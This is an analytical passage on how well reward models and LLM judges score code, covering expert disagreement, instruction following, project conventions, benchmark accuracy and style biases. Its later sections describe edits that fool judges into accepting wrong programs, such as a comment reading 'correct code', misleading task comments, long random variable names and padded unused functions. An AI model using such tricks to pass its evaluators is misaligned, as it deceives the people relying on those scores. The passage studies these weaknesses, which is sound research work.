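*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) divides preferences about code into those with an objectively verifiable best answer, such as correctness and security, and those without one, such as conciseness and complexity. The number of comments a function should have, for example, has no provably right answer.

Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, measured how much experts disagree about the second kind. They assembled 2,944 pairs of Python programs that solve the same problem but differ in one of four ways: the share of lines that are comments, how far the code is split into separate functions, how running time and memory use grow with the input, or a readability score that combines several features. Three experts from a pool of 73 rated each pair on a six-point scale, from strongly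 preferring one program to strongly preferring the other.

| Difference between the programs | Average gap between two experts' ratings |
|---|---|
| Comments | 1.93 |
| Splitting into functions | 1.81 |
| Complexity (time and memory) | 1.67 |
| Readability score | 1.49 |

Two people who rolled dice instead of reading the code would differ by 1.94 points on average, so the experts' ratings on comments varied about as much as random ones. In one pair, both programs computed Fibonacci numbers with the same code, but one had a comment above nearly every step. One expert strongly preferred the heavily commented version, and the other two clearly preferred the one with fewer comments.

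Each expert may have a firm and consistent view about comments, even though the experts disagree. A reward model isn't given the rater's identity, so it can only learn the average preference. If half of the raters like dense comments and half dislike them, that average is close to indifference, and the model will satisfy neither half. If the guidelines tell all raters to check for sufficient comments, as Nvidia's did, the model will probably learn to favour comments, even for users who find them annoying.

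The experts agreed more on readability, although a smaller gap could also mean that they found the differences minor and rated most pairs near the middle. The definition of readability also matters, because Mokhova and colleagues treat comments as a separate quality, while many raters would consider them part of what makes code readable.

They also surveyed 25 software engineers, most of whom work on company projects. The engineers said that preferences about all four qualities depend on the requirements of the company or project. For example, a bank may require a comment on every public function, while a team at a weekend hackathon may want none. The code alone doesn't show which preference applies.

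### Following instructions

Users can remove some of this ambiguity by stating what they want. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWE-IF*, first released as *Vibe Checker*, that following such instructions is the main quality that tests of functional correctness miss. They use "vibe check" to mean a user's intuitive judgment of whether the code feels right, reads cleanly and still does what the user meant.

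To measure this, they needed instructions that a computer can check. They started with more than 800 rules from Ruff, a linter (a tool that checks the text of a program for style problems and common mistakes without running it), and added some instructions about documentation outside the code. They then removed rules that were too narrow or overlapped with others, and rules that Gemini 2.5 Flash already followed more than 90% of the time at no cost to correctness. This left 30 instructions, a taxonomy they call VeriCode:

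| Category | Instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding style | 9 | Keep every line to at most 79 characters |
| Logic and code patterns | 9 | Use at most two branches in each function |
| Documentation | 6 | Write docstrings (descriptions inside the code) in Google's format |
| Error handling | 4 | Use Python's standard `OSError` rather than its older aliases |
| Libraries | 2 | Handle files with `pathlib` rather than older functions |

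Each instruction comes with a checker that returns pass or fail, and 27 of the 30 checkers use Ruff. Zhong and colleagues added five suitable instructions to each of 1,140 practical tasks from BigCodeBench and 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. They then measured separately whether the code passed the original tests and whether it followed the instructions.

The best of 31 models followed all five instructions on only 46.75% of the practical tasks when it received them in a single request. Adding the five instructions also reduced the average share of tasks solved by about 6% relative to the original score, although none of them required the code to behave differently. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but the result shows that following instructions and writing correct code can conflict.

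The link to human preference comes from LMArena, where people had cast more than 800,000 votes on coding requests. Zhong and colleagues combined their two measurements into one score for each model and checked how closely it matched the model's LMArena rating:

combined score = α × instruction following + (1 − α) × functional correctness

On the practical tasks, the best α was 0.4 for matching the ratings themselves (Pearson correlation) and 0.7 for matching only their order (Spearman correlation). The best weights were similar on the contest problems. In every case, the mix correlated with the ratings better than either measurement alone.

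Calculated from the tables in SWE-IF, the Pearson correlation with the ratings on the practical tasks is about 0.66 for functional correctness, 0.70 for instruction following and 0.75 for the best mix of the two, across the 30 models with ratings. The mix is only modestly better, and because the researchers chose α after seeing the ratings, it could not have done worse than either measure alone.

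The weight α = 0.4 depends on how widely the models' scores are spread, so it also doesn't mean that people care 40% about instructions. The instruction-following scores have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points and the correctness scores only 3.2, so even at a weight of 40%, differences in instruction following move the combined score more. Part of the spread in instruction-following scores is deliberate, because the researchers removed the instructions that were too easy.

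Functional correctness alone matched the ratings better than instruction following alone on contest problems, but worse on practical tasks. Zhong and colleagues conclude that users value correctness most in competitive programming and instruction following more in everyday work. That doesn't really follow, because they compared both benchmarks with the same LMArena ratings, which combine votes on all kinds of coding requests. A simpler explanation is that the contest problems separate the models better, with scores ranging from 22% to 85%, compared with 38% to 53% on the practical tasks.

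A more basic limitation is that few LMArena voters asked for 79-character lines, so they can't have been rewarding models for complying. A model that follows picky instructions is probably more careful in general, and voters may notice that care in other ways. The results support the claim that preference includes more than passing tests, but they don't show that instruction following is the other quality voters reward. Better evidence for its importance is that Nvidia told raters in its guidelines to consider instruction following before factual accuracy when judging correctness.

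BigCodeBench scores correlate at 0.66 with LMArena ratings across 30 models, even though BigCodeBench is one of the three benchmarks that had almost no correlation with Copilot Arena's ranking. The settings differ, so these results don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that functional correctness correlates with preference once the comparison includes enough models with clearly different abilities.

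### Fit to the project

An instruction like "use `pathlib`" is easy to score because it is part of the request. Most of a project's conventions are spread across other files, configuration settings, old discussions and the team's habits. A reward model normally receives only the conversation and the answer. Unless someone pastes the project's other files into the conversation, the model has no information about which helper functions exist, how the team names things or which libraries the team has stopped using.

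The data has the same gap. Wang and colleagues limited the conversation before each answer to 2,000 words and trained their scalar reward models on at most 4,096 tokens of text, which is a few hundred lines of code. Zhong and colleagues note that LMArena's coding data consists mostly of snippets and single files. Copilot Arena is a partial exception because its voters were working on their own projects, but its extension sent the language models only the open file. A developer could reject a completion because it duplicated a function in another file, and the recorded data would not show why.

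To see why this matters, suppose a team runs a blog and has saved Program A from the first section, the `dedupe` function that removes duplicates and keeps the order, in a shared file called `utils/lists.py`. A developer now asks for a function that returns the tags from a list of posts, without duplicates, in order of first appearance. Two answers come back:

```python
# Program C
from utils.lists import dedupe

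def all_tags(posts):
    return dedupe(tag for post in posts for tag in post.tags)

# Program D
def all_tags(posts):
    seen = set()
    result = []
    for post in posts:
        for tag in post.tags:
            if tag not in seen:
                seen.add(tag)
                result.append(tag)
    return result
```

Programs C and D are both correct and return the same list for any posts, so no test of their output can tell them apart. But the team would prefer Program C. If the team later decides that "Python" and "python" should count as duplicates, changing `dedupe` will update Program C, but someone will have to remember to update Program D separately.

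If a different team makes the identical request but its project has no `utils/lists.py`, Program C crashes on its first line, and Program D is the only usable answer.

The reward model receives the same request and the same two programs in both cases, so it gives the same two scores. If it scores Program C higher, it is wrong for the second team, and if it scores Program D higher, it is wrong for the first. A larger model or more training can't fix this, because the input doesn't include which team the scores are for.

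The model can learn how often each case occurs. Suppose the training data contains many pairs like this one, and the project has the helper in 30% of them. If raters always choose correctly for their project, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the model predicts a 30% chance that C wins, which means scoring C below D by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The model then has 70% pairwise accuracy on these pairs, but it is wrong for every team that has a helper to reuse. Much of the available preference data consists of standalone programs, so real reward models may well favor code like D too.

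*More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) compared pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from AI agents and from people, and found that the agents added significantly more redundant code instead of reusing what was there. Yet reviewers responded to the agents' changes with more neutral or positive emotions than to the human ones. The study's explanation is that reviewers check whether the code works but not whether it repeats existing logic. That is plausible, though people may also be less inclined to get angry at a bot.

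If the explanation is right, giving raters access to the repository would not be enough, because these reviewers already had it. Raters would also need instructions to look for duplication, and the reward model would need the relevant files as input to distinguish the two teams' requests.

The answers in the training pairs also have to differ in a quality before a reward model can learn from them whether people prefer it. Movva and colleagues call the features that vary between the two answers in a dataset its "measurable preferences". In a dataset of standalone functions, neither answer has a project helper to reuse, so even perfectly careful raters could not teach a reward model to prefer Program C.

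## How accurately do reward models pick the better program?

Researchers usually compare reward models by their pairwise accuracy on a fixed test set. The older test sets for code have become so easy that they no longer separate good models from bad ones. RewardBench and similar benchmarks rely on simple collections such as HumanEvalPack, in which people inserted bugs by hand into correct solutions to short exercises. When Paul and colleagues tested dozens of reward models on 628 HumanEvalPack pairs, the general model Athene-RM-70B scored 98.9% and the code model AceCodeRM-32B scored 97.9%, a difference of six pairs. On 825 pairs made from real bug fixes, the same two models scored 79.9% and 43.2%.

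### Testing five qualities separately

Those bug fixes are part of Themis-CodeRewardBench, which Paul and colleagues released in May 2026. It has 8,866 pairs in eight languages (C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby), and each pair tests one of five qualities. The labels come from very different places:

| Quality | Pairs | Main sources of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 4,778 | Faulty contest programs and their repaired versions, hand-inserted bugs, 825 bug-fixing commits |
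| Execution efficiency | 1,309 | Slow and fast solutions to the same problem, 238 commits |
| Memory efficiency | 289 | Almost all commits |
| Readability and maintainability | 1,499 | 1,371 commits, plus 128 fixes checked with CodeQL, a static analyser |
| Security | 991 | 769 commits, plus repaired versions of vulnerable programs |

None of these labels comes from a person comparing two answers to a request. The researchers' own collection of commits supplies 3,455 of the pairs (39%). To build it, they searched GitHub for single-file changes, sorted them by quality with small classifiers, and kept those that a project had merged and not reverted. Several language models then had to agree that each change had one clear purpose. The file after the change counts as the preferred answer and the file before it as the rejected one. Nobody had requested either file, so a language model invented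 a request that could have led to both.

Such a label reflects some human judgment, because a programmer made the change and the project accepted it. But the programmer had information that the reward model isn't given. If the blog team from the previous section replaced Program D with Program C because the team has the `dedupe` helper, the benchmark would mark C as better. The reward model would get only the two files and an invented request.

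The table below gives the pairwise accuracy of five models. Nexusflow's Athene-RM-70B, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward are general-purpose reward models. AceCodeRM-32B comes from the *ACECODER* project, which uses test results to pick the better program. Themis-RM-32B is Paul and colleagues' own model, trained on code pairs for all five qualities.

| Model | Correctness | Efficiency | Memory | Readability | Security |
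|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 67.1% | 77.2% | 75.5% | 78.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3% | 64.6% | 71.6% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8% | 61.3% | 66.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7% | 57.9% | 40.5% | 46.4% | 49.6% |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3% | 85.0% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 94.6% |

The three general models are fairly good at judging correctness and much worse at judging efficiency. Choosing at random would score about 50%. If a model always picked the better program in some pairs and chose at random in the rest, an efficiency score of 61% would mean it picked reliably in only 23% of pairs, and 67% would mean 34%. The same calculation for correctness gives about three-quarters.

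One likely reason is that people who compare answers rarely time them, so ordinary preference data contains little information about speed. The developers in Liu and colleagues' study also did worst on efficiency when ties were excluded.

Overall accuracy understates this weakness because more than half of the pairs test correctness. Athene-RM-70B has the highest overall accuracy of any model before Themis-RM, at 81.2%, but its average would be 77.1% if all five qualities counted equally.

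The benchmark includes 173 of the security pairs from CodePrefBench, on which Liu's developers scored 59.7%, so it allows a rare comparison between reward models and people. On these 173 pairs, Nemotron scores 60.1%, Skywork 65.9% and Athene 80.9%. An ordinary reward model can therefore match or beat a majority vote of three generalist programmers at spotting insecure code. That is a low standard, though, since Mistral Large 2 got nearly all of the full set right.

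Unlike the general models in the table, Themis-RM accepts a criterion prompt, an instruction that specifies which quality to score. This advantage explains little of its lead. When Paul and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter version a prompt listing all the qualities instead of the relevant one, its overall accuracy fell only from 89.8% to 88.2%.

A few models score far below 50% because ties count as mistakes. LMUnit, a generative reward model with 72 billion parameters, picked the right program in only 6.9% of the memory pairs, almost certainly because it gave both programs the same score most of the time.

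### What went wrong with AceCodeRM-32B

Ties can't explain AceCodeRM-32B's 46.4% on readability, because it is a scalar model and its scores are rarely identical. The more detailed results also don't support the idea that training on test results teaches a model to score readable code lower.

AceCodeRM-32B scores below 50% on the commits for every quality, including correctness (43.2%), efficiency (44.1%) and security (47.7%). It therefore tends slightly to score the older version of a file higher, whatever the reason for the change. The 7-billion-parameter version of AceCodeRM doesn't have this tendency and scores 59.4% on readability, while *CodeScaler*'s 8-billion-parameter model, which was also trained on pairs about correctness, scores 73.5%.

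A low score may also reflect a problem with how the model was run. Paul and colleagues measured an accuracy of 23.6% for AceCodeRM-32B on RewardBench, which is well below chance. Yet the same model scored 66.8% on JudgeBench, so a formatting problem seems at least as likely as a real preference for worse answers.

A version of Themis-RM-8B that Paul and colleagues trained only on correctness pairs provides a cleaner test of the same idea. It scored 90.3% on correctness, 62.3% on readability and 58.8% on efficiency. Training on correctness alone therefore left the model weak at judging readability and efficiency, though it still picked the better program more often than not.

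### Contest code, real commits and near misses

Accuracy on correctness depends heavily on where the pairs come from:

| Source of the correctness pairs | Pairs | Athene | Skywork | Nemotron | AceCodeRM | Themis-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalPack (inserted bugs) | 628 | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.6% | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| DebugEval (mostly LeetCode exercises) | 724 | 96.0% | 97.5% | 97.9% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
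| RunBugRun (contest submissions) | 2,430 | 85.0% | 84.9% | 88.1% | 70.6% | 92.0% |
| GitHub bug fixes | 825 | 79.9% | 77.5% | 75.8% | 43.2% | 93.2% |
| MBPP+Fix Hard (near misses) | 37 | 56.8% | 37.8% | 56.8% | 64.9% | 89.2% |

The three general models score 5 to 12 points lower on real bug fixes than on contest submissions. Some of that gap may come from the invented requests, which were written afterwards to fit both versions of a file and may leave out the detail that makes one version wrong. A contest problem states exactly what the program must do.

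The source of the pairs also affects comparisons between languages. Athene-RM-70B scores 76.6% on C# and 86.4% on Go, but all 188 C# pairs come from commits, while nearly half of the Go pairs are contest submissions. The lower score may therefore not reflect a weakness in C#.

The last row of the table covers programs that pass most but not all of their tests. Paul and colleagues conclude from it that reward models largely can't distinguish degrees of partial correctness. That may well be true, but the row has only 37 pairs. Random guessing would get between 13 and 24 of them right about 95% of the time, and the first four models got 21, 14, 21 and 24. These scores are consistent with guessing, but a model with some real ability could easily have got them too.

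An older Skywork model, based on Gemma 2, adds to the doubt because it gets 29 of these 37 pairs right despite scoring only 54.2% on the whole benchmark. That could be luck, given how many models were tested, or the better programs might share some surface feature that this model happens to score highly.

### How much of Themis-RM's lead would carry over to other data?

Themis-RM-32B scores highest on all five qualities, but it was trained on a lot of similar material, including 126,586 pairs from the same commit-mining process that produced 39% of the benchmark. To guard against direct leaks, the researchers used training commits from before March 2019 and test commits from June 2019 or later, drew the two groups from different projects, and removed training examples whose requests overlapped with the benchmark's.

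That rules out most memorisation, but the two sets still use the same definition of quality. To find readability commits, for example, the researchers trained a classifier on changes whose descriptions matched terms like "cleanup", "dead code" and "refactor", then filtered the results with language models. A reward model trained on 126,586 such pairs can learn what this process tends to select, which may differ slightly from what makes code readable.

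Some of the benchmark's other sources have no close match in the training data, so they provide a rough check:

| Test pairs | Close match in Themis-RM's training data? | Themis-RM-32B | Athene-RM-70B | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, commits | Yes | 90.2% | 77.5% | 12.8 |
| Readability, CodeQL-checked fixes | No | 59.4% | 53.9% | 5.5 |
| Efficiency, ECCO contest programs | Yes | 83.5% | 63.9% | 19.5 |
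| Efficiency, EvalPerf | No | 86.3% | 74.5% | 11.8 |

On efficiency, the lead shrinks but stays large. On readability, Themis-RM-32B's accuracy drops to 59.4% when the pairs come from a different source, not far above guessing. With only 128 pairs, the true figure could be from about 51% to 68%, still far below 90%. InternLM2-1.8B-reward, a much smaller general model, does better here, at 67.2%.

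Every model in the first table does much worse on the CodeQL-checked fixes than on the readability commits. Those fixes may be unusually hard, so it would be unfair to dismiss the whole lead because of them. But the overall readability score of 87.6% mostly measures performance on one kind of pair, which makes up 91% of the total.

### Finding a correct program among 40

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both need a reward model to rank many answers to one request. To test this ability, Paul and colleagues collected 40 solutions per programming-contest problem in each of C++, Java and Python, written by a mix of open language models. They ran every solution against the problem's tests and compared the results with each reward model's scores in two ways. Hits@10 measures how well the ten highest-scoring programs cover the completely correct ones, and rank correlation measures how closely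 the scores and test results agree on the order of all 40.

| Model | Pairwise accuracy on correctness | Hits@10 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 25–29% | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3% | 90–91% | 0.37 to 0.39 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 78.5% | 79–80% | 0.10 to 0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8% | 72–79% | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7% | 19–22% | 0.03 to 0.34 |
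| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3% | 97–99% | 0.50 to 0.54 |

Athene-RM-70B and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model score almost the same on pairs, but on this task Athene does about as well as random picking, with a Hits@10 of 25–29%. If Hits@10 is the share of correct programs that land in the top ten, picking ten of the 40 at random would score 25% on average. If it is the chance that at least one correct program is in the top ten, random picking would also score 25% when only one of the 40 is correct, and more when several are. A Skywork model with less than a hundredth of Athene's parameters does far better.

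Ranking a long list is harder than ranking a pair, but that can't explain a result this bad. If a reward model scores the one correct program in a list of 40 above any given wrong one 88% of the time, about 5 wrong programs will score higher on average, so the correct one will usually make the top ten. Athene's accuracy must have dropped sharply on these programs.

A plausible explanation is that the two tests use very different pairs. Most of the benchmark's correctness pairs contain a faulty program and a repaired version of it, so the two look almost the same apart from the bug. The 40 solutions come from several language models and can differ in length, layout and comments as well as correctness. If a reward model gives a lot of weight to presentation, presentation will hardly affect its choice between programs that look alike, but could outweigh everything else when they look different.

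The results for the smaller Athene-RM-8B are harder to explain. Its rank correlation is about 0.35, close to that of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, but its Hits@10 is only 34–35%. Perhaps it can identify hopeless programs but can't distinguish correct programs from merely decent ones.

A developer who chose a reward model for best-of-n by pairwise accuracy could have picked Athene-RM-70B and gained nothing on contest problems. Testing the model on lists of answers from the actual policy would have shown this.

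Reward models can also rank programs by more than correctness. *SecCodePRM* (2026) tested a reward model trained on security, using 20 candidate programs for each task in CWEval, a benchmark for secure code. Choosing the top one, three or five programs by the reward model's score found correct and secure code more often than choosing them by the language model's own probabilities. This is encouraging, although those probabilities are a fairly weak baseline.

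### Predicting what people vote for

BigCodeReward comes closer to measuring human preference, because its labels are the roughly 4,700 votes that people cast on BigCodeArena after both programs had run. Zhuo and colleagues asked 15 models to predict which program won each vote or whether the two tied, counting "both bad" as a tie. Each model did this once from the code alone and once with the execution results, which could include text output, error messages and screenshots.

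These were all LLM judges, which Zhuo and colleagues chose because few trained scalar reward models can take in images as well as text.

| Judge | Code only | With execution results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 44.2% | 46.2% |

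The 15 judges scored between 44.2% and 59.7% when they saw only the code. Random guessing among three options would give about 33%, but the true baseline is probably higher. When an expert rechecked a sample of the votes, the agreement was 80.4% and the kappa was 0.61. By the kappa formula from the second section, the disagreement expected by chance was 19.6% / 0.39, or about 50%, so the agreement expected by chance was also about 50%.

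Chance agreement can be that high only if one option received about half of the votes or more. If the 470 rechecked votes are typical, a judge that always gave that answer would score around 50% without reading any code, and several of the judges did little better than that from code alone.

Execution results helped 13 of the 15 judges, by about 5 points on average. Among those 13, the average gain was about 14 points for diagrams, 7 for problem solving, 5 for games, and 3 each for web design and creative coding. Zhuo and colleagues say problem solving gained less than games, but in their own figures it gained more on average. The small gain for web design is odd, since a web page was their main example of why people need to run code.

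The screenshots may be the cause. The judges saw only the initial state of each program, which shows a whole diagram but not whether a page's buttons work. For an algorithm problem, the printed output can show directly that an answer is wrong.

With the extra information, InternVL3-78B's accuracy fell from 57.3% to 46.8%, and a smaller model from the same family fell by a similar amount. InternVL3-78B dropped from 60.0% to 42.9% on web design but improved from 50.7% to 54.5% on problem solving, the least visual category. So it could use execution results there, and probably had trouble with the screenshots.

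Even the best judge matched the original votes much less often than the two experts, who each did so more than 80% of the time. The judges may also have used slightly different criteria from the voters. Their instructions gave the most weight to implementing every requested feature completely and accurately, while the site's users could vote for whichever program they liked.

In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) tested whether information about the voters would help a judge predict their votes. They set aside a fifth of BigCodeReward and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for recurring differences between the human votes and a judge's predictions, then turn these into written guidance, both general and for each type of task. Adding the guidance to the prompt of a Qwen2.5-VL-32B judge raised its accuracy on the other 3,785 pairs from 60.4% to 64.4% without any training. A more elaborate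 procedure, in which the judge also compared the programs on several specific criteria, reached 66.3%.

Breaking the decision into criteria did not help by itself. Li and colleagues tried five existing methods that score each program separately against a list of criteria and then compare the totals. With these methods, the same judge picked the better program only 48.1% to 55.0% of the time. Having it compare the two programs directly on each criterion raised the best method's accuracy from 55.0% to 61.8%. Separate scores probably miss some differences in quality, because two decent programs can both satisfy a criterion even when one does so much better.

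Newer models aren't always more accurate. Gemma-4-31B, released in 2026, scored 57.7% as a plain judge, below the older Qwen model. Neither study tested the strongest models now available, so LLM judges may be able to score above the mid-60s.

The results also don't show how well scalar reward models would do. These models also score each program separately, but their scores are much finer than those a judge writes as text. Running this test on a scalar model would require a rule for ties, such as counting any score difference below 0.2 as a tie, and some way for the model to use the screenshots.

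## Which surface features make reward models and LLM judges misjudge code?

Some features of an answer, such as its comments, variable names and length, can change its score without changing what the code does. A reward model learns to use these surface features from its training pairs, partly because raters like them and partly because they tend to appear in the better answer.

### How comments earn a score of their own

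Suppose that in a preference dataset, raters prefer the correct program to the wrong one 95% of the time when only the correct program has comments, but just 60% of the time when only the wrong one does. A few raters might then prefer Program B from the first section if it had the comment "Remove duplicates, keeping the original order" above its only line, even though that line doesn't keep the order.

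A very simple reward model could score a program from these two features:

reward = c × correct + m × commented

Each feature counts as 1 if the program has it and 0 if not. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first program. This gives two equations:

c + m = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

c − m = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41

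Correctness counts for more than comments because c is 1.67 and m is 1.27, and the model scores the correct program higher in every pair.

The model can rank a wrong program above a correct one once a second surface feature is added. If raters like a formatted explanation as much as they like comments, a wrong program with both scores 2.54, while a correct program with neither scores 1.67. The model then predicts that raters will prefer the wrong program 70% of the time, although they mostly chose the correct program in both kinds of pair.

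Real datasets can be worse, because good features often occur together. If the correct program had the comments in every pair, the data would determine only the sum, c + m = 2.94. A model with c = 2.94 and m = 0 would fit the raters' choices perfectly, but so would one with c = 0 and m = 2.94, which gives correctness no weight. The label is confounded, meaning it doesn't show which feature led raters to prefer the program.

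A reward model that is bad at finding bugs should also be easier to mislead with presentation. Suppose the correct program has the comments in 80% of the pairs, and the model can detect comments but not bugs. The commented program wins 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40%, or 84%, of all the pairs, so m rises from 1.27 to ln(0.84/0.16), or 1.66. The model now scores the wrong program higher whenever that program has the comments.

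### Length and formatting in trained reward models

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this from outside programming. A reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence about the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment. Changing one word to make the sentence false lowered the score by 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause to the end of the false sentence then raised it by 0.19, to 4.66.

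The code part of RM-Bench uses requests from HumanEvalPack. GPT-4o answered each request several times, and unit tests were used to find one right and one wrong answer for each, which left 228 requests. GPT-4o then rewrote the answers so that each came in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting.

Pairing each of three right versions with each of three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per request. Both answers have the same style in three comparisons, the right answer has the more elaborate style in three, and the wrong answer does in the other three. A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate in all three groups. One that scored answers only on style, with elaborate answers scoring higher, would be 100% accurate when the right answer is more elaborate and 0% accurate when the wrong one is.

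Across chat, code, maths and safety, the best of nearly 40 reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1%. It scored 89.0% when style favoured the right answer and 46.6% when style favoured the wrong one. The overall average is now out of date, since the best HelpSteer3-Preference models from 2025 averaged more than 82%.

The 2024 models did much worse on code:

| Accuracy on code | Style favours the right answer | Same style | Style favours the wrong answer |
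|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 69.0% | 60.5% | 48.5% |
| RewardModel-Mistral-7B-for-DPA | 48.7% | 54.5% | 58.5% |

Putting Skywork's first and last figures into the equations from the invented example gives a weight of c = 0.17 for correctness and m = 0.98 for a more elaborate style, almost six times as much. The same weights predict an accuracy of 54% for answers in the same style, close to the measured 57%. For Nemotron-340B, c is 0.37 and m is 0.43. This calculation is crude because it treats the share of pairs a model gets right as a probability for each pair and doesn't distinguish large differences in style from small ones. But it separates two faults in Skywork's scores, which barely distinguished right code from wrong and also depended heavily on style.

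A newer Skywork model gets nearly all of HumanEvalPack's own pairs right, while accuracy on RM-Bench's same-style answers is low. This is partly because the newer model is better and partly because the wrong programs differ. HumanEvalPack's contain inserted bugs, while RM-Bench's are GPT-4o's own mistakes, which are probably subtler and often come with an equally confident explanation.

The Mistral model in the last row has the opposite bias. It does best when style favours the wrong answer, only because it tends to prefer shorter, plainer answers. The two models with the highest overall scores on those comparisons, about 69%, share this bias and score below 60% when style favours the right answer. A developer therefore needs to check the gap between the columns as well as the last column.

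Code answers also varied much less in length than chat answers. Correct code answers averaged about 500 tokens in the short style and 660 in the longest, while correct chat answers ranged from 40 to 423. The difference of about a third in code length came with a 45-point gap in Skywork's accuracy, though formatting may explain part of the gap. The rewriting could also have broken some working programs, mislabeling a few pairs.

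Giving a reward model a separate output for correctness doesn't necessarily help. Nemotron-340B scores correctness and verbosity separately, so its correctness score should be the same for the short and detailed versions of an answer. When Liu and colleagues plotted both scores for RM-Bench's answers, the right and wrong code answers overlapped heavily. The model learned its correctness score from raters' labels too, and those labels can be confounded even when raters score correctness separately.

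### Comments in trained reward models

The team behind CodeFavor, Liu and colleagues (a different group from RM-Bench's), normally removed comments from its test pairs and from the training pairs that language models had written. To see whether this mattered, the team trained two pairwise models with and without comments, then tested each on pairs with and without them. The table gives the accuracy on correctness:

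| Comments in training | Comments in testing | Mistral Nemo (12B) | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 63.0% | 59.5% |
| No | Yes | 59.1% | 53.3% |
| Yes | No | 55.8% | 63.2% |
| Yes | Yes | 52.1% | 60.5% |

Comments at test time lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 6.2 points. With 660 pairs, the smallest drop could easily be chance, but accuracy fell in all four comparisons.

Training with comments had a less consistent effect. It lowered Mistral Nemo's accuracy by about 7 points whether or not the test pairs had comments, but it raised Mistral 7B's. But Mistral 7B's accuracy on security fell from 91.8% to 79.2% when both training and testing included comments. When the test pairs had no comments, both comment-trained models lost 9 to 11 points on efficiency, which suggests that they relied on comments to recognise fast code.

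The training data may explain some of this, because many of the preferred programs were a stronger model's revisions of a weaker model's code. If the stronger model also wrote more or better comments, CodeFavor would have learned from the labels to favour comments as well as better code.

The test pairs are also confounded because only the wrong programs came from a language model. Comments may have revealed which programs those were, and CodeFavor may have preferred the language model's style. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that language models favour their own kind of writing and that good-looking comments make faulty code more convincing. The experiment therefore doesn't show that comments would do as much harm if the same author had written them for both programs in a pair.

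### Edits that fool LLM judges

LLM judges can respond to the same features. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested this more directly by editing programs without changing their behaviour. They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one wrong human-written program per problem. They removed all the original comments, then made six kinds of edit.

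Each judge read a problem and one program, reasoned about it, and decided whether the program was correct. The results below are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on C++:

| Edit | Accuracy on correct programs | Accuracy on wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 79.3% |
| Comment with the words "correct code" | 81.8% | 63.5% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 60.7% | 80.0% |
| Comment implying a beginner | 56.2% | 85.7% |
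| Comments describing a different task | 50.7% | 86.3% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 69.5% | 66.7% |
| One unused function | 66.5% | 77.8% |

Adding the comment "correct code" made Claude accept about 32 more of the 200 wrong programs. Such edits misled all six judges in the study, but to very different degrees. Comments that described a different task lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%.

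These edits mostly changed how readily the judges accepted any program. With the "correct code" comment at the top, Claude accepted more wrong programs but also more correct ones, so its average accuracy across the two groups barely changed (72.3% before and 72.7% after). If every program had the same comment, a developer could still rank them fairly well, but the ranking becomes unreliable when only some programs have it. Adding the comment raised Llama 3.1 70B's acceptance rate for wrong Python programs from 17% to 42%, close to its 49% rate for correct programs without the comment.

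The effect of variable names is harder to explain as a copy of human taste. People generally find long random names hard to read, yet in most cases the judges were more likely to accept programs that had them. Moon and colleagues varied the length of the names for Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python. Single random letters made the judge stricter, but names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. Their suggestion that the judge associated such names with sophistication is only a guess.

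Length had a similar effect, but only in large amounts. A single unused function moved different judges in different directions. When Moon and colleagues added more of them to the Python programs, Gemini's leniency grew:

| Unused functions added | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

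Adding eight unused functions made the programs five to six times as long. Length may not be the only cause, because the functions came from correct solutions to other contest problems, and a judge that skimmed the file would mostly see competent code.

Larger judges were not reliably more robust. GPT-4o was more vulnerable to misleading task comments than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and Llama 3.1 70B was more vulnerable than the 8B version. Perhaps models that understand comments better are also more influenced by false ones. Asking Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict reduced some of the effects, but its accuracy on unedited programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

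All of these judges date from early 2025 or earlier. Current models are much better at finding bugs, so the effects are probably smaller now, but the study doesn't show by how much.

### Notes about an answer

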